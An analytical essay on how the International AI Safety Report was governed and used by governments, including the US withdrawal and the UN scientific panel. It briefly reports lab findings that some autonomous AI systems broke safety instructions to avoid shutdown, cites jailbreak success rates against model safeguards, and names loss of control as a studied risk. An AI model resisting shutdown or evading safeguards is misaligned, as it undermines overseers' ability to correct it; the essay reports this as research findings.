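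According to all three main editions, the experts, led by Bengio, "collectively" or "jointly" had full discretion over the content. But the rules give Bengio the final say, and he has well-known opinions about the dangers of AI. He tries to keep these opinions separate from the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the second edition, he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, but he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair. One man is doing this boundary work, and readers who distrust his opinions may not accept the distinction.

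His choice of colleagues is better protection, because two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are known for arguing that AI is a more ordinary technology than many safety researchers believe. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to every edition, and Kapoor helped to write both full editions.

### A secretariat in a British institute

Most of the staff work at the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. A few work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the rules, they advise him on whom to recruit, collect the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits, and advise on making the text suitable for policymakers. These tasks cover much of the communication, translation and mediation that Cash and colleagues expect of a boundary organisation.

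The arrangement gave the Safety Report steady staff from the start, which the Partnership never had. It also helps salience, because civil servants know what other civil servants can use. But a boundary organisation in Guston's sense answers to both sides, and most of these staff answer to one government out of about thirty. Britain owns the copyright and enquiries go to a British ministry, so an official elsewhere could reasonably wonder whether the report is British or international.

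Bengio wrote in the interim report that Britain's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him. Government nominees and companies commented on drafts, and the writers used some of their comments, so the British government's stronger claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" cannot be literally true. The defensible claim is that neither group could insist on a change.

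Britain has promised to keep the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The staff were still in the same institute when the 2026 edition came out.

Each main edition opens with forewords from a British minister and a minister of the country hosting or co-hosting the next summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. The forewords let ministers attach their own message to the science, and they give the scientists a sponsor at the summit without giving up control of the chapters.

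### Evidence without recommendations

The report's rules forbid policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes its aim as being highly relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive". The ban helps legitimacy, because governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same summary of evidence, and credibility, because nobody can accuse the writers of choosing findings to support a proposal. But it also makes the report somewhat less salient. The American security commission gave Congress draft provisions, whereas a minister who reads the Safety Report still has to work out what to do.

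The report has not always kept evidence separate from advice. The interim report states in its conclusion that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to broker consensus and put resources into addressing the risks. How much precaution to take is a political choice, even if many people would agree with that conclusion. The introduction to the 2025 edition leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be about ambiguous risks.

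Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This framing helps ministers understand the decision they face without making it for them. It stops well short of recommending a policy, though it is not perfectly neutral, since someone who considers the more extreme risks fanciful would not see a dilemma.

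Disagreement among the experts causes a similar difficulty. The writers report it objectively, as the rules require. The interim report records that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Reporting the full range helps credibility, and it helps legitimacy because experts on either side can recognise their own view. But a finance ministry can't do much with a forecast that covers nearly every outcome. For the 2026 edition, the writers therefore added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which are easier to plan with and will be easier to recognise as wrong if they are.

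### Companies, campaigners and unreviewed papers

The organisers at first excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, as Bengio explains in a note at the end of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The panel still included someone from a company, because governments chose its members and Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. The other outside advice was also narrow, since all five organisations thanked for comments were British and one was the institute that housed the secretariat.

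The note also acknowledges that leaving companies out meant losing knowledge, because they had driven most of the recent progress in AI and had published research on its risks. Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the companies that reviewed it, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The civil society reviewers in 2026 included groups from Africa and India as well as Britain and North America.

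Outside review can raise credibility, because a developer will notice technical mistakes that an academic might miss. It can also lower credibility, because the developer has an interest in how the writers describe its products. The reviewers also include campaigning organisations, which partly balances this interest and makes the process look fairer. The writers again decide which comments to use, which acts as a safeguard. However, IPCC authors must respond to the comments they receive, while the 2024 rules do not require this.

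The writers also had to decide what to count as evidence. Under the rules, they may use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but only if it is of high quality. The 2025 edition lists some signs of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, deals with the existing literature and possible objections, and explains its methods and their limits. Another sign is influence on the scientific community, which a paper a few weeks old has had little time to gain. These tests are sensible, but they leave a lot to the writers' judgement, whereas peer review involves other people's judgement too.

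The report's writers could not use confidential data, as Pouget and colleagues point out, so they lacked much of the most recent data that companies hold on what their models can do. When companies do publish data, the writers have to decide whether to rely on it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports how often attackers can get past a model's safeguards with specially designed inputs. Given ten attempts, they succeed about half the time, and the rate has been falling. The update attributes these figures to AI developers, and its source is a study cited by Anthropic that covers models from Anthropic and its competitors. Leaving the figures out would have deprived officials of a useful number, but including them means that readers have to place some trust in companies with an interest in the results.

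### Speed against review

The first full edition includes evidence only up to 5 December 2024, eight weeks before it came out. That is very quick compared with the IPCC, whose reports typically take five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. The text still fell behind, because during those eight weeks OpenAI published early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science.

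Bengio put a two-page note near the front of the report, labelled as the chair's own. Reopening the chapters would have meant new drafts and new comments with the Paris summit close, and saying nothing would have left ministers with an account that he knew was out of date. He writes that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that models could overcome earlier limits by using more computing power on each problem, so progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down. But he warns that there was no public information about how well o3 handled real work.

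The note made the report more salient to the people going to Paris. It also risked some credibility, because it relied on a company's disclosures about an unreleased product and gave one man's interpretation of them. The label limited this risk by letting a sceptic ignore the note and still trust the reviewed chapters. But the note was not fully separate from those chapters, because in it Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed the risks, so the most carefully reviewed parts of the report were also the most dated.

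*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) supported his interpretation in October 2025. It reported that many of the year's biggest gains had come from training models to reason step by step and from giving them more computing power when they answer. The best score on one set of real software problems had risen from 41% to over 60% in less than a year.

With the Key Updates, the organisers made this improvisation a regular procedure. Bengio explained in the foreword to the first update that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. On the day it came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) promised in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to maintain the full report's high standards, expert input and international backing.

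The updates had the same backing as the full editions, but their review seems to have been lighter. The first update had 18 writers and the second had 13, compared with 30 for the previous full edition. Their acknowledgements name eight outside commenters in total and do not list any organisations. The review was probably wider than the acknowledgements show, because the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. Still, neither update shows a review on the scale of the February 2026 edition, which 48 organisations reviewed.

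A lighter review matters less when a fuller one follows soon. Some findings in the updates reappear in the 2026 edition, such as the finding that 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Officials who needed findings quickly could use the autumn updates, while more cautious officials could wait a few months. Publishing a quick version first is one of the remedies mentioned earlier for such conflicts, but as usual it takes more work. The same two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, had to complete three publications in under four months.

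### A clear message against breadth

Only one of the 32 panel members had a disagreement printed in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the writers described the future of AI as undetermined, but feared that their language could suggest the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this might lead policymakers to take less notice of the report.

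Seoighe's complaint was about salience, and he did not dispute any particular finding. The complaint is reasonable, because officials look for evidence that bears on choices they can make, and a minister who concludes that no choice will help has no use for the evidence. The writers had tried to prevent that conclusion by stating repeatedly that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. They also described technical methods for reducing the risks, but added that all of these had limitations. They probably could not have sounded much more optimistic without overstating what the methods could do.

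In a second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to also assess the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the spread of information, and to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Some of this would have been hard to do under the rule against recommendations, since comparing regulations tends to suggest which ones are better.

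The tables of contents of the two later editions list no section for differing views. Bengio and his staff may have satisfied the members, or members who were not endorsing anything may have seen little point in objecting.

Pouget and colleagues cited Seoighe's dissent to support a wider complaint that the writers covered only AI's risks, although many countries care at least as much about its benefits. All three main editions acknowledge this limit and say that AI has many potential benefits before turning to the dangers. There is a good case for the limit, since a clear subject allows more depth and a study of risks need not also measure benefits. But the 2025 edition also tells policymakers that they must balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and it gives them evidence only on the risks.

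Pouget and colleagues thought a narrow scope might look like a decision to put the risks of advanced AI first, which could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology. They had in mind poorer countries, as well as China and France. But a wider scope would slow the work and give governments more to argue about. Restricting the report to general-purpose AI had already left out facial recognition and social media recommendation systems, which affect many people today.

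For a while the coverage broadened anyway. In his 2024 note, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to cover in more detail the unequal distribution of AI's benefits around the world and AI's effects on the environment. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on the environment, the global divide in AI research, privacy, copyright and market concentration.

None of these five subjects has its own section in the 2026 edition. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the writers limited the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation and effects on jobs, among others. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects they dropped. Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The narrower scope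 also brought the report back towards its original commission to cover frontier AI.

The narrower scope probably helps credibility, because the writers can examine each subject more closely, and it makes the report more salient to governments with their own AI safety institutes. It adds less salience for governments mainly concerned with access to the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, titled his "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and called for fair access to computing power and data. Two years earlier, Bengio had promised to expand coverage of a similar subject.

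The writers answer that other bodies, including the UN Panel, can cover the rest. In July 2026, as Mila announced, Bengio co-chaired the UN Panel's first report while remaining the public face of the narrower International AI Safety Report.

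## How governments used the International AI Safety Report

Within days of the Safety Report's first appearance, governments promised to use it. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed a statement on AI safety science. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they would draw on assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is strong language for a summit, but "where appropriate" left each of them free to do nothing, so only their later actions can show whether they used the report.

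Nobody appears to have published a count of how often policy documents cite the Safety Report. A researcher could make one with a database such as Overton, which indexes papers from governments and think tanks. The search would have to cover two names, because the interim edition was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. It would also make sense to count British documents separately, since Britain sponsors the report and has an incentive to mention it. Without such a count, the evidence consists of individual documents. Summit texts and English-language papers are the easiest to find, so uses in other languages may be missing.

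### Three summits

The day after the leaders' statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer one, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they noted the interim report and looked forward to the full version. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part, but China did not.

The ministers also described severe risks that advanced AI might pose, such as helping people make biological weapons or evading human control. The interim report covers the same risks, but it had come out only days earlier, when officials had presumably negotiated most of the statement. The British paper for the Bletchley summit had also described similar risks the previous autumn. Some officials may have seen drafts of the interim report through its advisory panel, but nothing in the statement shows that they did. Both Seoul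 texts are therefore graded only as a mention, the lowest grade of policy traction.

The first full edition came out twelve days before the Paris summit of February 2025. A UK Government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, called it "the global handbook on AI safety". The release also quoted the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, who expected the findings to inform crucial discussions in Paris.

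Governments may have used the report in private, but the summit's final statement does not mention it. The statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, acknowledges a long list of other work, including the OECD's, the G7's Hiroshima process, a UNESCO recommendation and the African Union's AI strategy. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but did not name the report commissioned at Bletchley.

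The summit statement probably said little about AI's risks because the organisers had other priorities, not because of a low opinion of the report. Transformer's *Leaked* describes a draft of the statement dated 30 January, the day after the report came out, that already barely mentioned those risks. The organisers had therefore chosen to focus on access to AI, jobs, energy and development before most delegates could have read the report. In the framework's terms this is a failure of salience, although the report came out in time for the summit and its writers could have done little to prevent the failure.

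A government's position on a summit statement is a poor guide to its opinion of the Safety Report. China was among the 58 states that signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States did not want the statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and the environment. Britain refused partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, but it continued to sponsor the Safety Report.

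A year later, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi opened its declaration with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its themes included developing human capital and broadening access to AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the declaration. It contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, so it has no provision traceable to the Safety Report.

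### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, which are the main subject of the Safety Report.

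The two documents also shared people. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, starting in the autumn of 2024 while he was finishing the first full edition of the Safety Report. His vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, was one of that edition's writers. The report should have had its best chance of shaping regulation here.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess:

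- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

The Safety Report covers all four, but the chapter never names it. Samwald and colleagues refer to "international approaches" and to a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble. That paragraph already mentions weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and disinformation, and it describes how AI might lower "barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons, a phrase that reappears in the Code. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out, so the Code's drafters could have produced much the same list without the Safety Report.

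The drafting history supports this. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks, two of which are not on the final compulsory list: large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final chapter mentions discrimination only as an example of a further risk that companies should consider, and places automated research under loss of control. The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report discussed bias at some length, so drafters following it closely would have had reason to keep discrimination on the compulsory list.

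The Code appeals to the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete, and the interim Safety Report had appealed to it too. This similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the principle has been in the EU's treaties since the 1990s and European drafters did not need to learn it from Bengio.

The drafters were willing to name an outside study that gave them something they could use. They cite a report by the American research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft, as an example of guidance that companies can compare their own security with. RAND set out specific security measures, whereas the Safety Report's own rules prevent it from making recommendations. The OECD's definition of AI also gave the drafters something they could use.

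The Safety Report may still have affected the Code through Bengio and Privitera, who had spent months discussing the evidence with experts and government nominees. The Harvard team would expect this kind of influence. But Bengio already knew the subject well when he became the report's chair, and the EU might have chosen him anyway. No known document links the Code to the report, so the Code does not get the middle grade.

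Companies could also use the Safety Report later, when they apply the Code, because signatories must gather evidence that is not specific to their own model, for example by reviewing literature and forecasting trends. They must also take account of relevant information from the EU's scientific panel and from any other initiative that the AI Office endorses for the purpose. The AI Office could therefore give the Safety Report an official role without changing the Code.

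### California and other adopters

The evidence of use is better in California. The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 relied on the Safety Report to describe what AI could do and what might go wrong. This case gets the middle grade because it is documented that an official body adopted the report's description of the problem. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had also helped write the Safety Report, so the endorsement was not wholly independent.

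Legislators then used the California report in SB 53, but they copied its proposals on matters such as incident reporting and how to set thresholds, and the Safety Report makes no such proposals. The Safety Report helped to establish that there was a problem worth legislating about, while others supplied the content of the law. Its influence is harder to trace in other states. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that New York has a similar law and that seven other states have introduced bills with significant similarities. Even if all of those bills derive from California's, nobody could say how much the Safety Report influenced them, and their sponsors may not have read it.

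In most other documented responses, governments welcomed the report or passed it on. The Australian government has a web page for each full edition, with a short summary, a link, and the names of Australia's panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed. The pages don't tie the report to any Australian rule or programme, but the one for the 2026 edition does turn evidence into advice. The department notes there that the report makes no policy recommendations, then draws its own sensible conclusion from the uncertain outlook that policymakers, among others, need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices".

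Republishing the report still has some value. An Australian official is more likely to read a report on an Australian government site, and the listed organisations have a reason to mention it in their own submissions. But republishing takes little effort, and a government can do it without anyone senior reading past the summary.

Singapore went further by hosting a conference in April 2025 at which AI scientists agreed on priorities for safety research. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) presents the resulting paper as a sign that experts still agreed after governments had disagreed in Paris. The scientists said their paper built on the Safety Report. This is another case for the middle grade, although the agenda that changed was mainly for researchers, many of whom would have had similar priorities anyway.

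AI safety institutes should be among the report's most natural users, because they have staff who can follow the technical detail. Ten of the report's backers formed an international network of such institutes in 2024. The members aim for a common understanding of risks based on the work of their own institutes and "the broader scientific community", according to the part of their mission statement quoted by NIST, the American standards institute. The Safety Report fits that description, but so do many other sources. Institutes that test models themselves often have newer information than the report contains, so they may gain less from it than a ministry with no laboratory.

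| Document | Who adopted or wrote it | Use of the Safety Report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' statement, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Named, with a promise to use such assessments | Mention |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Notes the interim edition | Mention |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Not named | None |
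| Singapore research priorities, May 2025 | Scientists at a conference Singapore hosted | Starting point for a research agenda | Framing |
| California report, June 2025 | Experts appointed by the governor | Account of AI's capabilities and risks | Framing |
| EU Code, safety chapter, July 2025 | Independent experts, for the EU | Not named, though two of its drafters also wrote the report | None documented |
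| SB 53, September 2025 | California legislature | Indirect, through the California report | None traceable |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | No concrete commitments to trace | No change traceable |
| Australian web pages, 2025 and 2026 | Australian government | Summary and link | Mention |

It is hard to find published evidence that any national strategy or law took a provision directly from the Safety Report. In February 2026, a law firm wrote on its blog, Inside Privacy, that the new edition's evidence was likely to be a reference point for several regulatory initiatives, without naming them. The prediction is reasonable, since lawmaking is slow and the first full edition is less than two years old. The scientists at Villach also waited about three years for heads of government to take up climate change.

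### The American refusal

The United States was among the 30 countries named in the 2025 edition, but it declined to back the 2026 one. Bengio confirmed this when the new edition came out, and said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. There is no official explanation for the decision, so the reasons have to be inferred.

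Credibility is the least likely of the three attributes to have changed. The chair was the same, the process was similar, and more outside organisations had reviewed the text. No American official seems to have publicly disputed any of the report's findings.

Salience is only a slightly more promising explanation. The 2026 edition concentrated on dangers at the frontier of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Trump administration still cared about these dangers, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to test advanced models for such threats to national security. The administration wanted an American centre to do the testing with American companies, so it may have seen little need for an international summary. But the Biden administration also had its own testing institute, and it had still supported the report.

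Legitimacy is a better candidate, though the reasons to question the report's legitimacy were the same in January 2025, when the United States allowed its name to appear. An official who distrusts international bodies could object to a report with a British secretariat and a chair who publicly favours international agreements on AI. Even Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, written for the university where two of the contributors worked, called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report".

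The American administration had changed. The 2025 edition came out nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, so nearly all the American involvement in it took place under Joe Biden. The 2026 edition was the first that the new administration could follow from start to finish, and by then its position was clear. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that he was not there to talk about AI safety and, according to Axios (2025), that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who had negotiated American entry into the Partnership five years earlier and was now Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

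A refusal depended on what the incoming government thought of international cooperation on AI risk, not only on the change of government. Britain also changed government in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives who had commissioned the report, but the new ministers kept the secretariat and continued to promote the work.

The United States did endorse a different international text on AI, the New Delhi declaration, less than three weeks after the Safety Report came out. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but not for any concrete steps, and it gave no international group the job of assessing dangers from what are mostly American products. This pattern is consistent with a political objection to international assessments like the Safety Report, though the officials who commented on the drafts may also have objected to particular passages.

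A defender of the framework could correctly reply that the officials of 2026 were a new audience with a higher threshold for legitimacy. But if the threshold rose because voters had elected a different president, the election explains the refusal, and "legitimacy" is only a name for what the new officials disliked. A better test is whether Bengio could have kept American support by running the process differently. It is hard to think of a change that would have worked, short of dropping the report's international character or most of its subject.

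The report's design limited the damage from the American refusal, because US officials had no IPCC-style power to hold up the final text. The loss of one name was mostly symbolic, but it matters because most of the leading developers are American. Those companies continued to review the report, and California's law remained in force. The report has several audiences in the United States, and state lawmakers have had more use for this kind of evidence than the White House has.

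Lawfare describes how the G7 as a whole moved from early enthusiasm about AI to concern about safety, and then back to messages about prosperity. The United States withdrew its backing from the Safety Report, but the other six members kept theirs. A government can therefore put growth first and still back the report, so a general loss of interest in safety cannot explain why only the United States withdrew.

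China and the EU both backed the 2026 edition, but backing only requires a government to nominate an expert and let its name appear, so it is weak evidence that either used the report much. The EU has binding rules for the same models, and its regulators might need the report's evidence. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement but signed the ones in Paris and New Delhi, and its support for the report may be partly a way to show that it cooperates when the United States does not. No Chinese regulation has a publicly documented link to the report. By mid-2026 the difference between the United States and Europe was also plain in other forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes American participants stressing AI adoption while Europeans stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

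### Objections to the scope

Governments of poorer countries have rarely attacked the Safety Report in public, but their reservations are easier to see in the texts they have helped to write. The ministers in Seoul, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, asked for more help for developing countries to design and use AI. The Paris statement, whose signatories included Senegal and Cambodia, listed making AI accessible and reducing digital divides first among its priorities. Ministers who mainly make decisions about electricity, training and the price of computing power will find little on these subjects in a report on emerging risks.

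One reply is that such countries face these risks too, often with weaker defences. Criminals who use AI for fraud or hacking can choose victims anywhere. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the 2026 edition also reports that AI systems perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A health ministry considering an American chatbot for patients who speak Wolof would want to know this before signing a contract.

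The reply correctly shows that parts of the report are relevant to poorer countries, but it doesn't show that the report answers the questions their governments consider most urgent. Some of these governments also lack the staff to act on what they read, as Frank Biermann found with environmental assessments in India. A ministry with two people working on AI may agree with every finding about cyberattacks and still be unable to respond.

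Researchers who put present harms first have a different worry, that attention to speculative dangers, such as losing control of AI, draws money and political effort away from people AI already harms. Unions and campaigners made this complaint about the Bletchley summit when they wrote to Rishi Sunak beforehand, and the report faced it too because it covers the same subject.

Much of the 2026 edition is about harm that is already happening, including scams, blackmail and fake pornography, which mostly targets women and girls. It also discusses companion apps that may encourage emotional dependence, and a study in which doctors became worse at spotting tumours after several months of working with AI. The report is restrained where evidence is weak. It found little sign that AI-generated content was manipulating people on a large scale, cited research showing no significant effect on total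 employment so far, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

Critics can fairly answer that they have spent more time documenting other harms. The report narrowed its scope after the 2025 edition and dropped several of those, including bias and environmental damage, so an official who regulates hiring software or the water use of data centres would learn more from the 2025 edition. Bengio makes a good case for covering fewer subjects in more depth, but that official would then have to rely on other assessments, which only works if they exist and are as careful.

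The writers could not have satisfied every audience by changing the report's scope. Some of the governments that signed the Paris statement would have welcomed more on the environment, but the United States reportedly wanted to keep that topic, among other subjects, out of the statement. The 2026 edition left the environment out, and the United States still declined to back the report.

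## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN Panel and the Safety Report both summarise research without recommending policies, and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the first and chairs the second. They differ mainly in who authorised the work, what it covers and where the experts come from. Governments can use the UN Panel for evidence on the environment, human rights and access to AI, as well as on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

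The UN Panel is a partial test of the framework. If governments that ignored the Safety Report use the UN Panel's work, the chair's reputation cannot explain the difference, but higher salience or legitimacy might. The test is only partial because the UN Panel differs from the Safety Report in mandate, scope and membership all at once, and because it has worked for less than a year.

### The mandate and the vote

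The proposal for the panel came from an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Governments accepted it in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, and then took 11 months to settle the details. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as arduous. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

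The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN Panel forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The UN Panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners created by the same resolution.

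More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the forty places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel. Guterres picked a list of forty, 19 of them women. They come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

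The Assembly had approved the list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Ukraine supported the Panel itself, but its representative objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

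The American representative called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She cannot have been objecting to the quality of the UN Panel's work, because it had not yet met. The terms had not changed since August, when the same administration let them pass without a vote. American diplomats could easily have forced a vote then. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that they forced one the same day on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Between August and the representative's statement, Kratsios spoke against international control of AI at the Security Council, and the Safety Report came out without American backing nine days before the vote. The UN Panel had a mandate from the whole Assembly and two American members, but neither made it more acceptable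 to Washington, which suggests that the United States objected to international assessment of AI in general.

Other governments said in the same debate what they wanted from the UN Panel. The European Union's speaker called scientific excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, to be a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice. Governments made these statements before there was any report, so they were not reacting to its findings. The statements suggest that rich countries would judge the UN Panel mostly by its independence and methods, while China and many poorer countries would judge it by whether it dealt with their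 problems and listened to them.

### The preliminary report

The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after they first met. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presents findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic effects;
- security, wider systems and the environment;
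- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

According to its web page, the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The best score on one difficult mathematics test rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and one study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. But nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

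Much of the report concerns the unequal distribution of AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The members cite a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. They also report that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit local conditions. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use mobile money and a local language.

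Some findings would help a ministry with a modest budget. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. A health minister could conclude that buying the software without paying for follow-up care would achieve little. On jobs, the panel's members contrast a fall of about 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. They take this as evidence that institutions matter, which is plausible, although the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25.

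The members also describe the Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. Bengio, a chair of both the report and the panel, probably brought the phrase with him, so its appearance in a UN document is weak evidence of how governments received the Safety Report.

The quick schedule left little time for review. The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They describe wider consultation with outside experts as a later step, and they thank donors and staff in their acknowledgements but no outside reviewers. Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, AI Policy Labs (2025) suggested in a submission to the UN that a scientific advisory board provide oversight and peer review, but the resolution did not create one. The latest Safety Report had a much wider outside review. The label "preliminary" on the UN report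 is a fair warning to readers, though governments received the report as the evidence for their first Global Dialogue.

### A prediction from 2024

In August 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. Wide participation and a wide scope win political support but make an assessment slower and less coherent, and relying only on peer-reviewed research leaves out companies' latest data.

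They therefore recommended two reports. Scientists and governments would write the first together at the UN, broadly as the IPCC does, covering a wide range of subjects every few years. Independent scientists would write the second every year, only on the risks of advanced AI. The international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host the second report, and Britain might have to keep its own process going until a host was ready. The two groups could share experts or staff, but too close a connection might slow down the independent scientists and make the UN process less inclusive.

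Pouget and colleagues also warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. Robert Trager, who had helped convene the workshop behind this work, returned to the question the following spring with Morse and Lall. Their *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy in a single body. Their detailed plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), included an advisory council of 40 member states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

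Governments adopted neither plan. They set up a scientist-led UN process, and the Safety Report carried on beside it.

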